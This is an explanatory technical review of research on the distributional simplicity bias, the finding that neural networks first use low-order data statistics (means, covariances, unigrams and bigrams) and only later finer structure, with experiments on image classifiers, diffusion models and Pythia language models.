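# "Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity" (Belrose et al., 2024): the distributional simplicity bias and its use in arguments about AI alignment

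## The claim and the mathematical argument for it

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) argues that a neural network first uses simple statistics of its training data, such as the average brightness of each pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later uses finer structure. This tendency is called the distributional simplicity bias, or DSB. Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope, Lucia Quirke, Alex Mallen and Xiaoli Fern, of the research group EleutherAI and Oregon State University, posted the paper in February 2024, and it appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The last preprint version adds a sixth author, Brennan Dury.

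A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each adjustment, which is called a step. A copy of the network saved at a given step is a checkpoint. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out what a network learned at different points in training.

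The paper starts from the old question of why deep networks trained in the ordinary way usually do well on new data. They have enough weights to fit almost anything, and can even memorise a training set in which every picture has a random label. A network can also be "poisoned" so that it fits its training data perfectly but behaves randomly on everything else. Since these bad solutions also have low training loss, low loss cannot explain why ordinary training usually finds good ones. Something must favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, and researchers call whatever does so an inductive bias. The distributional simplicity bias (DSB) is one candidate.

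### Moments

A moment is the average, over a data set, of a product of input values, and its order is the number of factors. First-order moments are means. When values are measured from their means, second-order moments are variances and covariances, and third-order moments give coskewness.

Two small distributions show why the order of the loss polynomial matters. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Let B be 2 with chance 1/5 and −1/2 with chance 4/5. The mean of B is 2/5 − 2/5 = 0 and its variance is 4/5 + 1/5 = 1, the same as for A. The third moment is 0 for A and 8/5 − 1/10 = 1.5 for B. If a network's loss on an input x is x², its expected loss is 1 on both distributions. If the loss is x² + cx³, where c is not zero, the expected loss also depends on the third moment because of the cubic term, so it is 1 on A and 1 + 1.5c on B.

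### Where the idea came from

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They began with a case simple enough to solve, a single artificial neuron that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve. The neuron has to separate two classes of points, which fill two rectangles in the first two coordinates. The other coordinates are noise.

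Expanding the equation for the weights in powers of the weighted sum gives a sequence of classifiers. At the lowest order, the weights turn towards the difference between the two class means. At the next, they turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that corrects this difference for the covariance within each class. The order after that adds no new statistical information. The following one adds the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the fourth moment that the means and covariances do not already fix, and this tilts the weights towards the best possible boundary. In simulation, the neuron passed through these stages in turn. Its boundary stayed a straight line throughout, so the statistics that set the line's direction became more complex while the kind of function the neuron computed did not.

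This calculation is hard to extend even to networks with two layers, so to study larger ones Refinetti and colleagues built "clones" of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The simplest clone replaces each class with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that has the right mean and covariance but no other structure. Two closer clones come from image-generating networks. The team trained the same image classifier, a ResNet18, from the same starting weights on the real pictures and on each clone, then tested every version on real pictures. For about the first 50 steps, the classifier trained on the Gaussian clone was as accurate as the one trained on real pictures. For the two closer clones, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

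The pattern also appeared in several other architectures. It appeared again in a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so random starting weights are unlikely to be the whole cause. The evidence is less precise above order 2 because no distribution can have a nonzero cumulant of order 3 or higher and only zero cumulants after it. The better clones therefore capture higher-order structure in general, without isolating any one order. Results with them support the claim that networks learn finer statistics later, but don't establish whether they learn the third order before the fourth.

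Belrose and colleagues reversed this design. They trained networks on real data and tested the checkpoints on synthetic data, because they considered this more directly relevant to the networks people use.

### The expansion of the loss

Their theoretical case rests on a Taylor series, which rewrites a smooth function around a chosen point as a constant, plus a term in the distance from that point, plus a term in its square, and so on. Let L(x) be the loss on input x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed, and let μ be the mean input. Expand L around μ and average over the data:

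E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ Σ Lᵢⱼ(μ) Cᵢⱼ + ⅙ Σ Lᵢⱼₖ(μ) Sᵢⱼₖ + …

Here Lᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼₖ are second and third partial derivatives of the loss, C holds the covariances, S holds the third-order moments around the mean (the coskewness), and the sums run over all pairs and triples of coordinates. The first term is the loss on the average input. There is no first-order term because deviations from the mean average to zero, so the mean matters only as the point where the loss and its derivatives are evaluated. The remaining terms multiply the second derivatives by the covariances and the third derivatives by the coskewness. For the toy loss x² + cx³ on B, the series gives 0 + ½·2·1 + ⅙·6c·1.5 = 1 + 1.5c, as before.

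This gives "using statistics up to order k" a definite meaning. If the first k orders approximate a network's loss well, then the network will have nearly the same loss on any two data sets that agree in their first k moments, even if the data sets look very different.

Belrose and colleagues argue that the early terms should matter first, partly because higher-order moments should be smaller. If all inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, multiplying a product by another input can't make it larger. If the coordinates are also independent, the moments should shrink exponentially with their order, which roughly offsets their growing number. The series also multiplies the nth-order term by 1/n!, which is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24 for orders two to four. As long as the derivatives are "reasonably well-behaved" in the untrained network, the contribution of each order falls off factorially.

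The third reason concerns training. As the network learns, its derivatives come to correlate with the moments of the data, which can inflate the later terms. Belrose and colleagues find it "natural to suppose" that the terms grow in order, starting with the second, then the third. They add in a footnote that the early terms make up most of the loss at the start. Gradient descent would therefore plausibly act on them first, until they offer little further reduction in the loss.

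The series is exact if the loss is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series) over a wide enough region and the data have finite moments of every order. Pixels and text satisfy the second condition, but many networks fail the first because they use the ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Belrose and colleagues reply that analytic functions can approximate a ReLU arbitrarily closely. That is true, but closer approximations have larger higher derivatives near the kink, and the decay estimate holds only if those derivatives stay moderate.

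The independence assumption is more awkward. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and if pixels were independent, every covariance between different pixels would be zero and the second-order term would lose most of its interest. The shrinking size of higher-order moments also does little to offset their growing number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, hence about 4.7 million distinct second-order moments and 4.8 billion third-order ones, while one more factor of typical size 1/2 only halves a moment. At the orders anyone can measure, the higher-order terms would therefore have to be small mainly because the derivatives are small, which is assumed rather than derived.

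Most importantly, the series describes a network with fixed weights and has no equation for how they change during training. The argument assumes that later terms grow one after another, which is what it needs to show. Some of the 2023 results also suggest that learning is less orderly than this. Networks trained on the two better CIFAR-10 clones behaved alike long after both had diverged from those trained on the Gaussian clone, even though the two clones presumably differ in their third- and fourth-order cumulants. Refinetti and colleagues concluded that probably only part of each cumulant matters at a given stage. The expansion therefore gives a good definition and a reason to expect the DSB, but doesn't prove it.

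### What later theory adds

Proofs exist for small models, and they measure difficulty by the number of examples a network needs. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, start from the result that online SGD needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples to recover one direction hidden in the order-p cumulant of d-dimensional data. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models, from easy to hard*, proved a similar gap for a one-neuron model of a denoiser, the component that image generators use to remove noise. The model learns a covariance signal from roughly d examples but needs at least about d³ for a fourth-order signal, so with a thousand input values the requirement rises from thousands of examples to at least about a billion.

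Real networks start using higher-order statistics much sooner than that. A full-sized denoiser in the same study, trained on CIFAR-10, relied on means and covariances alone for only about 1,000 steps. One explanation is that the hidden causes of the pairwise and higher-order structure are correlated. Bardone and colleagues showed that, in that case, learning the pairwise structure can help the neuron find the higher-order structure, nearly eliminating the delay between the two.

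Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found another shortcut. They split images into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. A small network that learned to tell cotton from lace used amplitudes first and phases later. The phases alone were very hard to learn when all the amplitudes were equal. But in natural images, long waves are much stronger than short ones, and this unevenness helped the network learn phases faster even when both classes had identical amplitudes. Low-order structure can therefore help a network learn high-order structure even when the low-order structure doesn't distinguish the classes.

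*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the strict ordering, because a high-variance direction in the data can outweigh the advantage of low order. The paper studies kernel regression, a simpler method that behaves like certain very wide networks. How early kernel regression learns a given polynomial of the inputs depends on a coefficient for the polynomial's degree, multiplied by the data's variance along each direction the polynomial uses, once per factor. If the variance is 0.5 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a cubic pattern along the first gets 0.5³ = 0.125 and a linear pattern along the second gets 0.01. The cubic is then learned first unless the coefficient for linear patterns is more than 12.5 times the one for cubics. Ordinary multilayer networks learned such polynomials in the predicted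 order on a CIFAR-like data set.

The most general account of learning in stages is Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the loss has zero slope in every direction but some path still leads down. The theory shows that the solutions of a narrow network reappear inside any wider one, typically as saddles, and that once training enters certain regions of weight space, it stays there. If two units (neurons, filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture) have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Starting from small weights, training can move along such regions from one saddle to the next. As it does, the loss plateaus, drops quickly as the network starts to use one more effective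 unit, and plateaus again.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to two causes. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because weights grow exponentially, and fastest along the strongest correlation between input and output. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the cause is chance differences in the starting weights, because the unit with a head start outgrows the rest. Large random starting weights generally eliminate the stages, and networks built on the tanh function probably lack them even with small ones. The analysis of how the weights move during training covers only two-layer networks, though Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, have worked out the first escape from a saddle in deeper ones.

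In this theory, "simple" means having few effective units, so it does not supply the missing proof of the DSB, which concerns the order of the statistics. Either ordering can occur without the other. A linear network trained on squared error learns in stages even though it depends on second-order statistics throughout, and the single neuron studied in 2023 moves from means to covariances to fourth-order statistics without ever having more than one unit. The theories agree about the start of training. When the weights are small, the lowest-order term that the data do not cancel dominates their motion, and in a simple two-layer network a low power of the weights goes with a low power of the inputs. This supports the first stage of the DSB better than the Taylor series of the loss does, but we can infer much less from it about the later stages.

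### Neighbouring biases

The DSB also differs from two better-known ideas. The first is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying, low-frequency part of a function before the high-frequency part. Spectral bias describes the function a network computes, whereas the DSB describes the data. In a position paper on training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that neither is a straightforward generalization of the other, but suggest that both might reflect a single preference for patterns that are frequent in the data. The second idea is a prior towards simple functions, which means that among the functions that fit, networks end training with one that has a short description. A network could show the DSB early in training and still finish with a very complicated function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of a simplicity prior in *A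 Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, and predict that a network drops a simple shortcut for a complex feature only once it has enough data to justify the longer description.

### Two tests

Belrose and colleagues propose two interventions to find out which statistics a checkpoint uses. In the grafting test, they give pictures of trucks the low-order statistics of birds, using optimal transport to change the pictures as little as possible, and check whether the network classifies them as birds. In the deletion test, they keep only the low-order statistics of the truck class and check whether the network still classifies the result as a truck.

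A data set cannot simply lack higher moments, so deleting them means replacing the data with a maximum-entropy sample. This synthetic sample matches the chosen statistics and is otherwise as random as possible, so it adds no further information. If the chosen statistics are means and covariances and the values are unbounded, the maximum-entropy distribution is a Gaussian. Its higher moments are not all zero (with variance 1, the fourth is 3), but they are determined by the means and covariances. In the earlier example, the Gaussian that replaces B has mean 0, variance 1 and a third moment of 0, so the average of the loss x² + cx³ changes from 1 + 1.5c to 1, while the average of the loss x² stays at 1.

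Grafting tests whether low-order statistics can change the network's answer, and deletion tests whether the network can classify images without higher-order statistics. If the DSB is right, early checkpoints should pass both tests. Later checkpoints should be increasingly likely to still label a truck "truck" when it has the colours and correlations of a bird. The same reasoning applies to text, where the frequencies of short word sequences replace moments.

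## Controlled tests on image classifiers

For the grafting and deletion tests, Belrose and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on real pictures and tested checkpoints from throughout training. They used five image datasets, each with ten classes. MNIST has handwritten digits, Fashion MNIST has items of clothing, and SVHN has house numbers from street photographs. CIFAR-10 has animals and vehicles at 32×32 pixels, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Belrose and colleagues built the fifth, CIFARNet, from 200,000 pictures in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Its pictures are 64×64 pixels, and its classes roughly match those of CIFAR-10.

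The size of CIFARNet matters because the tests require a covariance matrix for every class. A 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 values, so each matrix has about 150 million entries. With 20,000 pictures per class, the estimates are usable but still noisy, because the number of pictures in a class is only about 1.6 times the number of values in a picture. The ratio is the same in CIFAR-10. To reduce the noise, Belrose and colleagues applied shrinkage, which pulls a noisy covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

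Most of the networks were ConvNeXt V2 models, which slide small filters across the picture, or Swin Transformer V2 models, which use attention within small windows. Each type was trained in five sizes. Training lasted 2^16 steps of 128 pictures, or about 168 passes over CIFAR-10, but most of the interesting changes happen early (2^10 steps are only about 2.6 passes). These models used the AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight, and their learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps. To check whether these choices mattered, Belrose and colleagues also trained RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, using SGD with momentum and no gradual rise in the learning rate.

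### Grafting

The simplest edit, coordinatewise quantile normalization, works on one pixel at a time. To edit a picture of a truck toward the bird class, it finds where each pixel's value ranks among all truck pictures at that position and replaces it with the value of the same rank among bird pictures. If the top-left pixel is redder than in 70% of truck pictures, the edited pixel is redder than in 70% of bird pictures. The new value is F_B⁻¹(F_A(x)), where F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the shares of classes A and B with a value of at most x at that pixel. The edit leaves the correlations between pixels largely intact. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a Pekinese dog, with goldfish as the target class, the grass turned a slightly darker green and the fur reddish, but the dog remained easy to recognize.

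Quantile normalization changes a pixel's variance as well as its mean. The bounded shift is designed to change only the mean, by adding the same amount to a pixel's value in every picture of the class. If this would push a value past the maximum of 1, the algorithm sets that value to 1 and raises the others further to reach the target mean. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in three pictures, and the target mean is 0.8. Adding 0.2 to each would take 0.9 to 1.1, so the algorithm sets that value to 1 and adds 0.25 to the others, giving 0.75 and 0.65. Belrose and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the target mean with the smallest possible squared change.

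To graft covariances too, they use the optimal transport map between two Gaussians:

T(x) = M(x − μ_A) + μ_B, with M = C_A^(−1/2) (C_A^(1/2) C_B C_A^(1/2))^(1/2) C_A^(−1/2)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the class means, C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices, and the power 1/2 means a matrix square root. For a single pixel, M is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If trucks have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, and birds have 0.5 and 0.2, a truck value of 0.45 becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.6. For a whole picture, M stretches the distribution of trucks along some directions and squeezes it along others until its covariance equals that of the birds. Other matrices could do this, but M moves the pictures least in average squared distance. The map gives even non-Gaussian data exactly the target mean and covariance. It can't give trucks the higher-order structure of birds, because it is linear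 apart from the shift, so the trucks keep a distorted form of their own.

### Deletion

The deletion test replaces a class with synthetic pictures. For the first-order version, Belrose and colleagues draw every pixel value independently from the values that this pixel takes in the class. This preserves each pixel's whole distribution, including its variance, so "first-order" is slightly inaccurate, as it is for quantile normalization. Only about one in 1,500 of a CIFAR-10 picture's second-order moments concerns a single pixel, so the excess is small by that measure. They also derive a stricter version that keeps only each pixel's mean and draws each value from a density proportional to e^(−bx) between 0 and 1. Of these two versions, only the independent-pixel one is among the four conditions they list for the experiments.

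For second-order samples, Belrose and colleagues drew from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the class. A Gaussian is unbounded, so these images can contain values brighter than white or darker than black, and a network might respond to those values instead of to the missing structure. The researchers knew of no formula for the maximum-entropy distribution that also stays within the pixel limits, so they started with a set of synthetic images and adjusted the pixels by gradient-based optimization until the means and covariances matched. The optimization also maximized an estimate of entropy based on each image's distance to its nearest neighbour, which kept the images from becoming copies of one another.

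This takes about 65 seconds on one graphics processor for all of CIFARNet. Matching the third-order statistics as well takes far more computation, because the coskewness of a CIFARNet class is a table of 12,288 × 12,288 × 12,288 numbers, which would need nearly eight terabytes. Belrose and colleagues avoid computing the whole table by comparing one slice of it between the real and synthetic pictures at each optimization step, and the full job takes 36 hours.

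Memory and computation requirements also explain why all the pictures are small. Doubling the height and width multiplies the memory for a covariance matrix by 16 and the computation for the transport map by 64. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, one class's covariance matrix would take up about 90 gigabytes, and estimating it without shrinkage would require more than 150,000 pictures of that class.

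### What the networks did

In the grafting test, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the target class. A network that ignored the edit would score far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because it would confidently predict the original class. On CIFAR-10, every network scored well above 10% early in training. Pixelwise edits shifted predictions towards the target class from roughly 2^4 to 2^12 steps, with a peak near 2^9 steps, or 1.3 passes through the training data. With second-order edits, ConvNeXt scored over 40% at 2^10 steps.

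A peak of 40% means that low-order statistics determined the answer for many pictures but far from all. Even if they determined every answer, the peak would be below 100%, because after 2.6 passes a network still mislabels many real birds. Its accuracy on real pictures at the same step is therefore a fairer comparison.

The deletion test gave a similar order. Accuracy on independent-pixel samples peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on Gaussian samples. Second-order samples with valid pixel values came next in the order. Belrose and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the third-order samples.

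On some datasets, networks early in training classified independent-pixel samples more accurately than real pictures. Belrose et al. call this remarkable, but a plausible explanation is that neighbouring pixels in real pictures vary together, which makes average brightness vary more from picture to picture. If σ is the standard deviation of one pixel value and the average correlation is 0.2, the average brightness of a CIFAR-10 picture has a standard deviation of about 0.45σ. With independent pixels, it falls to about 0.02σ. A difference of 0.1σ between the average brightness of two classes would be hard to detect among real pictures but clear among synthetic ones. A network that relies on class means should therefore classify the synthetic pictures more accurately. This supports the distributional simplicity bias, but it also means that peak accuracy on synthetic pictures is a poor measure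 of how much the network relies on each order of statistics.

Later in training, accuracy on the synthetic pictures fell, often to below 10%. Belrose et al. interpret the resulting U-shaped loss curves as confirmation that networks become progressively sensitive to higher-order statistics. The grafting results support this well, because the edited truck still has the shape of a truck and the trained network classifies it by shape. The deletion results are more ambiguous, because fully trained networks have had no exposure to images like coloured static and may fail on them even if they still rely heavily on means and covariances in real pictures.

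The fall was small on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, probably because means and covariances capture almost everything about those images. Maximum-entropy samples that match only these statistics look like digits when based on MNIST, but look nothing like their classes when based on CIFAR-10. A network that has learned higher-order statistics is unlikely to misclassify the synthetic digits.

SVHN is a different kind of exception, because no network beat chance on its first-order samples. Belrose and colleagues suggest that house numbers vary too much in colour, font and background for simple features to distinguish the digits. For example, some numbers are light on dark and others dark on light. If both are equally common, a pixel on the stroke of a 7 is brighter than its surroundings in half the pictures and darker in the other half, so the differences cancel in the mean. Two pixels on the same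 stroke still brighten and darken together, so the covariances still carry information about the digit. Classifiers can only start with the lowest order that differs between the classes, which may not be the first.

Model size had very little effect on the curves, although even the largest of these networks had only tens of millions of weights. Image size may matter more. The highest accuracies on second-order samples were somewhat lower on CIFARNet than on CIFAR-10, and Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn higher-order statistics sooner when the input has more dimensions. If so, the early stage could be even shorter for images of ordinary size.

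The two grafting peaks on CIFAR-10 are only about one pass through the training data apart, and both occur while the learning rate is still rising. Ricci and colleagues saw a similarly short gap when they tested their cotton-and-lace classifier on pictures with the phases swapped between the two classes. At first, the classifier did about equally well on the swapped and original pictures because it still relied on amplitudes, but its accuracy on the swapped ones soon fell behind.

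None of these tests can distinguish a preference for low orders from a preference for frequent patterns, the alternative Biderman and colleagues suggest. Low-order patterns may happen to be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. Separating the two explanations would require pictures in which a higher-order pattern is common and an informative low-order one is rare.

### Training without the low-order differences

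If networks learn low-order statistics first, removing the differences between classes in those statistics should slow learning. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) tested this by editing the training images of CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN. It measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve (loss on held-out images against amount of training data), where a larger area means slower learning.

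Giving all the classes the same mean slowed learning across architectures, and making the networks wider did not remove the effect. On a version of CIFAR-10 with every pixel rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the area rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for a plain multilayer network, but only from 5.09 to 5.20 for ConvNeXt, an increase within the margin of error.

Giving all the classes the same covariance as well raised the area for the plain network further, to 11.41, but lowered it to 1.67 for ConvNeXt, which means the edit made the task much easier for ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring" and attribute it to the way the edit changes the pictures. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the original pictures all lie inside one high-dimensional box. The edit applies a different linear map to each class, which slants the box differently for each class, and a flexible network can learn to recognize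 the slant. The second-order grafting test uses the same kind of map, but its networks train only on unedited pictures, so they can't learn these slants.

The timing of the backfiring fits the DSB. In the early passes, ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly on these pictures than on pictures edited in any other way. The loss dropped sharply only after about 16 passes, to below its final level on unedited pictures. The networks learned slowly while they had no low-order differences to use, then found a higher-order clue stronger than any in the original data.

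Two gentler edits avoid the traces. One applies the same map to every picture, whatever its class, but leaves some of the covariance differences in place. In most cases it slowed learning less than equalizing the means alone, even though it includes that step. The other adjusts the pictures by gradient-based optimization. It slowed learning in every architecture, but in plain networks it did so much less than the exact edit. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing the directions of greatest variance may itself help training. The experiment therefore supports the early importance of means fairly firmly, and that of covariances less firmly.

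### The same order in diffusion models

All of these networks learn from labels, so the statistics that matter are the ones that differ between classes. Diffusion models don't need labels. They learn to predict the noise added to a picture, then generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Bardone and colleagues found that these models also use low-order statistics first.

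The full-sized denoiser in their study was a U-Net trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. They tested it on real pictures and on two Gaussian copies, one matching only the mean of the real pictures and the other matching both the mean and covariance. At first the loss was the same on all three. Then the loss on the mean-only copy stopped improving while the other two losses kept falling. After about 1,000 steps, the loss on the real pictures fell below the loss on the copy with matching mean and covariance. At 100 pictures per step, that is about two passes over CIFAR-10, close to the point at which ConvNeXt responded most to second-order grafts. With greyscale photographs of faces, the losses separated in the same order, but the curves were noisier.

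A linear denoiser's squared error contains no products of more than two inputs, so its average error must be the same on real images as on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. If the two losses differ, the network must have learned something nonlinear that depends on higher-order structure.

To explain the order, Bardone and colleagues use artificial data called the mixed cumulant model, in which an input is

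x = √β_u λu + √β_v νv + z

The vectors u and v are fixed directions, and β_u and β_v set the strength of their signals. The variable λ is Gaussian, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z is noise. The signal along u increases the variance in that direction, so it appears in the covariance. Along v, the noise shrinks enough to keep the variance at 1, the same as in directions without a signal. With β_v = 1, every input's coordinate along v is +1 or −1. This coordinate has the same mean, variance and third moment as a standard Gaussian, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3. A denoiser can therefore find v only through fourth-order statistics, as long as λ and ν are independent.

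The denoiser in the proof has one neuron with a weight vector w of length 1. The overlap α between w and the hidden direction is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. In d dimensions, a random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d. Bardone and colleagues show that α then grows at a rate proportional to α^(k−1), where they call k the diffusion information exponent. It is the lowest order at which the data differ from a standard Gaussian in a way that the neuron and its loss can use.

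The order k is 2 for the covariance signal and 4 for v. With 10,000 dimensions, α starts near 0.01, so the initial growth rate is proportional to 0.01 for the covariance signal and to 0.01³, or one millionth, for v. Most of the training time goes into this initial search. For orders of 3 and above, the number of examples needed is about d^(k−1), apart from logarithmic factors, which is why fourth-order signals require about d³ examples.

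The U-Net began to use higher-order structure after about 100,000 examples, far fewer than the billion or so that this formula gives for a greyscale CIFAR-10 picture, which has 1,024 values. Better algorithms might reduce the requirement to about d², or a million examples, which is still more than the U-Net needed. Bardone and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their idealized setting, where the higher-order signal is the only one. The setting is also sensitive to whether w can change length. If it can, then for a single neuron with one of several common activation functions, w shrinks towards zero and the neuron learns nothing, though networks with many neurons can avoid this.

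The formula for x also shows why a positive correlation between the hidden causes λ and ν can nearly eliminate the delay, provided that the initial overlaps of w with u and v have the same sign. When λ and ν vary together, the covariance gains a term that mixes u and v, so the pairwise statistics already contain some information about v. In data like these, learning second-order structure is less separate from learning higher-order structure than the DSB suggests.

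## Measurements on language models during training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. Tokens, unlike pixels, are not numbers, so Belrose and colleagues first had to define a moment for text. They give each position in the sequence one coordinate per token in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the token at that position is 1, and the others are 0. If the vocabulary is "apple" and "pear", "apple apple pear" becomes (1,0,1,0,0,1), with two coordinates for each word.

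The product of the second and fifth coordinates is 1 if the text has "pear" in first position and "apple" in third, and 0 otherwise. Its average over a collection of texts is a second-order moment, and also the probability of finding those two words in those positions. For a collection with equal numbers of "pear apple apple", "pear pear apple", "apple apple pear" and "apple pear pear", it is 1/2. Squaring one of the factors doesn't change the product, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

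Belrose and colleagues define an n-gram statistic as the probability that n given tokens appear at n given positions. They prove that every moment of text encoded as 0s and 1s is an n-gram statistic, and vice versa. A network converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. They also prove that if two collections of text have the same n-gram statistics up to order k, their embeddings have the same moments up to order k. This is because each embedding coordinate is a weighted sum of the 0s and 1s, so a product of k coordinates expands into a weighted sum of products of k 0s and 1s. The converse can fail because a vocabulary usually has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so two collections with different token frequencies can have the same mean embedding.

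The definition also covers tokens that are not adjacent, such as "the" and "dog" in "the brown dog". Belrose and colleagues left these "skip-grams" out of their experiments because of the memory and storage they would need, so the experiments test only part of what the theorems cover. A text of 2,049 tokens, the length they used, contains about 2.1 million pairs of positions, of which only 2,048 are adjacent, though adjacent pairs probably carry much more than their share of the information.

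### The Pythia models

The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained these models on a large text collection called the Pile and released them with checkpoints from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test on them. From token counts in the Pile, they generated unigram text, in which each token is drawn independently according to its overall frequency, and bigram text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. They also generated 3-gram and 4-gram text, using counts from a subset of the Pile. All four kinds of text are maximum-entropy samples for statistics of adjacent tokens.

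Belrose et al. measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text.

On both kinds of text, the loss fell steeply to a trough between 2^6 and 2^8 steps, rose until about 2^10 steps, then fell again. The trough and the rise both occurred in the first 1% of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, each of which covers about two million tokens. The loss consistently reached its trough earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The unigram trough was also higher, but that was likely anyway because unigram text has higher entropy, so only the timing is evidence for the DSB.

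The DSB predicts the first fall and the rise that follows. A model that relies on word frequencies does well on random words drawn with the right frequencies, but does worse on them once it has learned grammar. Belrose et al. note that Choshen et al. (2022) had already found that language models first behave like unigram and bigram models and later diverge from them.

Belrose and colleagues compared up to ten training runs for each of the smaller model sizes and found that the curves hardly changed with the random seed. They also retrained the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, using a learning rate that rose over 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run. This had no consistent effect on the curves' overall shape, so the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to explain it.

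The loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose, although the 3-gram loss plateaued at about the time the unigram and bigram losses rose. Text generated from longer n-grams is more natural, so a model's predictions on it worsen less as the model learns more complex statistics, much as trained classifiers still recognized synthetic MNIST digits. The test therefore shows the order of learning clearly only for unigrams and bigrams.

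### Why the loss falls again

Image classifiers showed no second fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute the one in language models to in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text, without any change to its weights. After a few hundred tokens of jumbled words, a capable model can detect that the text has no grammar and predict from word frequencies instead. A classifier processes each image separately, so it has no earlier context to use.

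If this is right, the loss late in training should decrease from the beginning of a text to its end. Belrose and colleagues checked this at six checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight model. At the earliest ones, the loss was the same at all positions. By step 1,000, it decreased somewhat over the course of unigram texts, and after step 8,000 it decreased more strongly. On bigram texts, the decrease appeared only after step 8,000. In the later checkpoints, the loss also rose briefly at the start of each text. That makes sense because unigram text can't be distinguished from real text at the first token, or bigram text at the first two, so the model starts by predicting ordinary language.

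Belrose and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The timing fits well for unigram text, where in-context learning appears just as the loss stops rising, but less well for bigram text, where the loss starts to fall again at about step 1,000 and in-context learning is visible only after step 8,000. Six checkpoints may be too few to show when in-context learning begins, or something else may cause the early part of the fall. Disabling the parts of the network that carry out in-context learning would be a stronger test, since the second fall should disappear if in-context learning causes it.

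In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all models learn n-gram statistics early, and that more sophisticated features later displace these statistics in smaller models, while larger models have enough capacity to keep both.

### Predictions on natural text

A model may do badly on jumbled words because they are unfamiliar, the same problem the deletion test has with images. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided this problem by using real sentences. They took about 78,000 words in context from web pages, excluding sentences that occurred in the models' training data. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with the log-probabilities from 1-gram to 5-gram counts of the training data. They did this for 1,418 combinations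 of model, random seed and checkpoint.

The correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this agrees with another measurement by Belrose and colleagues, the distance between Pythia's predictions and those of n-gram models.

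The pattern also appears outside transformers, the architecture behind Pythia and most other large language models. Michaelov and colleagues trained six small transformers, six small Mamba models (a state-space architecture) and six small RWKV models (a recurrent architecture), all on the same texts in the same order. From training step 80 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million weights and trained on only about two billion tokens, so evidence for larger models of these types is missing.

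Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from a word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Together, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, when the influence of unigram probability peaked. They still explained at least half at every later checkpoint, even in the largest models, so simple statistics account for much of a trained model's behaviour. Trained models also still give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify.

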